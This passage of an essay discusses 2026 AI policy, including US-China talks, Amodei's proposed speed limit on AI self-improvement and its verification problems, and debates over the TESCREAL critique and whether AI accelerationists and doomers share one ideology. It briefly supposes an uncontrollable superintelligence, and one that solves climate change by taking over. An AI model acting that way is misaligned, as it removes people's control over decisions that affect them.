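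In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Bessent still planned to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, but also said people had to watch it and be careful.

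These agreements could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident. They don't slow the race, but they show that each government is willing to discuss the subject, which people who accept the third premise can easily overlook.

Alexandr Wang, who helped write the case for deterrence by sabotage and now runs AI at Meta, published an essay on 22 November warning that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to depart from the "default path". The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

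### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

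A wait of this kind directly limits the loop. However clever the machines become, a 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the rule limits only how often a better model can join the research, not how much its many copies then achieve. If one generation could make its successor a hundred times as capable, four rounds a year would still be far too fast. Companies could also evade the limit by making a series of small changes to an existing model, unless the law defined what counted as a new one.

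It would also be hard to check that a rival was obeying. The New Indian Express compares the proposal with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where governments couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei cites the later agreements that limited missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, so Amodei's first step matters more for a treaty than it may seem to, though Chinese laboratories would have to admit them too.

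Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar disagrees, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The choice between the two positions depends on whether anyone can control such a machine. A ban by the United States alone would also leave open what China would do.

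Some people think the United States could slow down without waiting for China. mtslive argues in *America First* that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, so the need for a global agreement may be smaller than people assume. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, as Amodei's request for a crackdown implies, slower progress in America would also slow them. The race argument's third premise is then too strong, because a rival that will not stop may still be unable to overtake. This objection holds only while the gap is large. In the growth model, a laboratory with a two-month lead that stopped for two months would have no lead left.

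*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sets out four options and argues that the government could already impose limits on American companies with very little preparation. Events in 2026 lend this some support. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But stopping a release is easier than stopping research inside a company, where a self-improvement loop could run for months on models that nobody outside had used.

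## Does a shared premise make these camps one ideology?

People who want to race to superintelligence and people who want to slow down often both expect that AI will soon improve itself. Some critics conclude that the two sides hold one belief and disagree only about whether superintelligence will save people or kill them. *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, calls them two sides of the same coin. According to the LessWrong essay *Humanity's Gambit*, the book's reason is that both sides treat advanced AI as something like a god.

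### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most developed version of the charge that these camps form one ideology in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanism advocates using technology to remake human minds and bodies, and Extropianism and singularitarianism grew out of it. Cosmism adds the hope that our descendants will spread through the universe and redesign it. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better. The others are effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

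Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that the movement inherited values and prejudices from twentieth-century eugenics. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, so that people can develop safety protocols for them.

The idea of an intelligence explosion entered these camps through singularitarianism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes a shared vision in which superintelligence ends scarcity and death and posthuman minds fill the galaxy. Some who held this vision then began to worry that superintelligence would turn on its makers. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, also by Torres, calls the resulting disagreement a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put accelerationism and effective altruism an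 inch apart, and both about three feet from AI ethics, which studies the harms AI already does.

The two camps have personal links. Several early figures on both sides had been on the Extropians' mailing list, and Verdon took the name of his company, Extropic, from the Extropians' word "extropy". Some AI-risk writers accept that the camps are related. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except building human-level AI.

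Torres also shows that the two sides' hopes are closer than Verdon admits. Verdon says that e/acc, unlike its opponents, has no loyalty to the biological body. But Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature could be an existential catastrophe, and Toby Ord has written that keeping humanity as it is forever might squander its potential. Asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough people must survive to rebuild the population, because they would still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday".

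E/acc wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise value. Both goals require energy and space, so their supporters would do many of the same things at first, just as Jessica Taylor's paperclip maker and her benevolent AI would. But Torres overstates the similarity in calling the two visions virtually indistinguishable in practice, because a galaxy of busy machines that felt nothing would be a success by Verdon's measure and a disaster by Bostrom's. Verdon does say that losing consciousness would be the worst outcome, but his measure does not take consciousness into account.

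### Did the shared belief pay for the race?

Gebru and Torres also hold that the ideas had an effect, whatever their holders intended. Torres's summary of the claim in a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, is that the race to AGI emerged from this movement.

Some early backers were involved in more than one camp. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Peter Thiel backed the Singularity Summit and DeepMind, then joined Musk and Altman in starting OpenAI. Globaia's summary of the First Monday paper also lists him as a major funder of the Rationalists. People who took the intelligence explosion seriously, including some who feared it, therefore helped to create the companies that are now trying to automate AI research.

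The belief explains much less about later investment in AI. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits, and a company that sells a useful coding assistant can attract investors who have never thought about superintelligence. The writer Ozy Brennan, a critic of the TESCREAL idea, points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

### Is the Singularity a secular religion?

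The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the whole vision in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix 2025), he said that technology billionaires have found "almost a religious faith" that persuades them their own interests match humanity's. He says this faith assumes without question that today's AI will lead to AGI and then to superintelligence. His point about self-interest fits investors such as Andreessen but not Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the research that his admirers in the industry are paid to do.

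The comparison with religion is older than Becker's book. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Farrell goes back two centuries to the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. Farrell describes the quarrel between e/acc and the doomers as a schism. Torres lists parallels with religion: eternal life, resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen, and a God that engineers will build, which will be a demon if they build it badly.

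Kurzweil is the best example of a forecaster with a strong reason to want his forecast to be right, although it could still be right. "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of Becker's book that shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, who died in 1970. Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, and to produce a convincing copy. Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to his father's death.

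His predictions about ageing also resemble prophecy. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 people who looked after themselves would gain a year of life expectancy for each year they lived, and more than a year after that.

Becker finds a similar problem in one of Kurzweil's charts, which shows milestones in evolution and technology arriving faster and faster. He says it depicts a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. People also remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of milestones drawn up in 1900 might well have seemed to converge on 1900.

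Insiders noticed the resemblance to religion long ago. Max More warned against waiting for the Singularity as if it were salvation. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that objective evidence for a singularity had appeared just as the approach of 2000 was stirring up religious excitement.

Vinge could not show that the forecast's resemblance to apocalyptic prophecy was an accident, but the resemblance doesn't show that the forecast is false either. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats predictions of AI doom as a new form of that prophecy, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That conclusion doesn't follow, since prophets have long foretold plagues and wars, which do happen.

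Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. That is a fair defence of hope, but Becker's main complaint is about certainty, and the camps differ in how certain they are. Kurzweil has kept the same dates for decades, and Yudkowsky is sure that current methods will lead to disaster. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Cunningham's group, unlike most believers, published a figure that could show them to be wrong. They calculated how strong the self-improvement loop would have to be for an intelligence explosion and reported that it wasn't there yet.

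### What an idea's origin can and cannot settle

Whether AI self-improvement would keep speeding up depends on how AI research works, not on whether the idea appealed to Extropians, eugenicists or people afraid of death.

Becker told Hendrix that there was no science behind these people's claims about AI. That was too strong, because Erdil and colleagues had already estimated the returns to software research in 2024, though their range was consistent with either an intelligence explosion or none. dw2blog (2025), whose author takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, argues that Becker's book attacks weak versions of the real concerns. This criticism is fair if it refers to the book's attack on Kurzweil's charts, since the growth models don't rely on them.

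The premise is also older than the movements in the acronym. Becker notes that in 1951, 37 years before the first issue of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, Good wrote that a machine would probably pass from intellectual inferior to superior once it could do its own programming. Turing and the AI pioneers Ray Solomonoff and Marvin Minsky also considered superintelligent machines. These men did not all arrive at the idea separately, since Good had worked under Turing, and Minsky, who later taught Kurzweil, wrote for Good's 1962 anthology.

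More recent arrivals include Hinton and Bengio, who built their reputations on neural networks and in 2026 put their names to a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* gives the example of Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who became known for criticising social media and joined the people worried about AI after ChatGPT appeared. His case shows that people from outside these camps can come to fear AI, but not that the idea of an intelligence explosion is what persuades them.

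If twenty people who read the same books and went to the same conferences expect an explosion, their agreement is weaker evidence than twenty separate judgements. A common background can also hide an assumption. Becker's best example is climate change, which Altman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt have proposed to solve by building AGI first. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need and lack political agreement, so a superintelligence could solve the problem only by taking over. This objection would stand even if the explosion happened, and it applies to AI-risk writers too, since Omohundro also mentioned reversing global warming among the benefits. It is weaker against the hope of curing cancer, because people don't yet know how to do that.

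### Opposite policies

Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label refers to something real. A medieval peasant hearing Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, such as voting and equal laws, and might need the phrase "liberal democracy" to make sense of it. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars.

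The shared premise doesn't settle what to do about AI. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people. They also disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and a government has to resolve that question before it writes a law. The New Atlantis names AI safety as one of the chief adversaries of effective accelerationism (e/acc), though its founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object to letting fear direct it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos and treats existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critics of present-day harms as three separate groups.

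Torres is an awkward case for the map of ideologies. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On the most urgent policy question, Torres is therefore close to Yudkowsky and far from Andreessen, although the map puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen almost in the same place.

### People who don't fit

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who changed camps but kept the premise. He founded his institute to hasten the explosion, and he still expected one after he came to fear it. Torres rightly cites this history as evidence that the camps are related, but it also shows that the premise alone does little to determine whether someone welcomes or fears the explosion.

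Other people share the fear without the premise. Cannell doubts that a machine could improve itself suddenly, yet expects people to lose out to AI over time. Verdon also doubts a sudden explosion but puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". All four combinations have at least one prominent supporter:

| | Fears a catastrophe from AI | Thinks the danger small or exaggerated |
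|---|---|---|
| Expects an intelligence explosion | Yudkowsky | Andreessen |
| Doubts a sudden one | Cannell | Verdon |

Belief in the explosion doesn't define either camp. Nick Land fits into a single ideology even less well, because the loop he describes is capitalism as a whole, not a machine that designs machines. The acronym TESCREAL has no letter for his thought, and Torres sees only "some connection" between e/acc and Land's work.

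The claim also exaggerates how many of the AI-risk writers' opponents share the premise. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, argues that only a handful of them want machines to replace humanity. Most doubt that AI will become as powerful as the AI-risk writers or that handful expect, and regard it as one more useful technology. Sacks's views are closer to theirs than to Land's.

Gebru and Torres's claims about the founders are well supported. A small network of people who read one another's work started or funded several of the organisations that now lead the race, as well as some that oppose it. Many of them, whether cautious or not, assume that posthuman minds should one day fill the galaxy. Few people outside the network have had any say in that goal. Brennan, who defends much of the bundle, agrees that the discussion needs more people who didn't read science fiction obsessively at sixteen.
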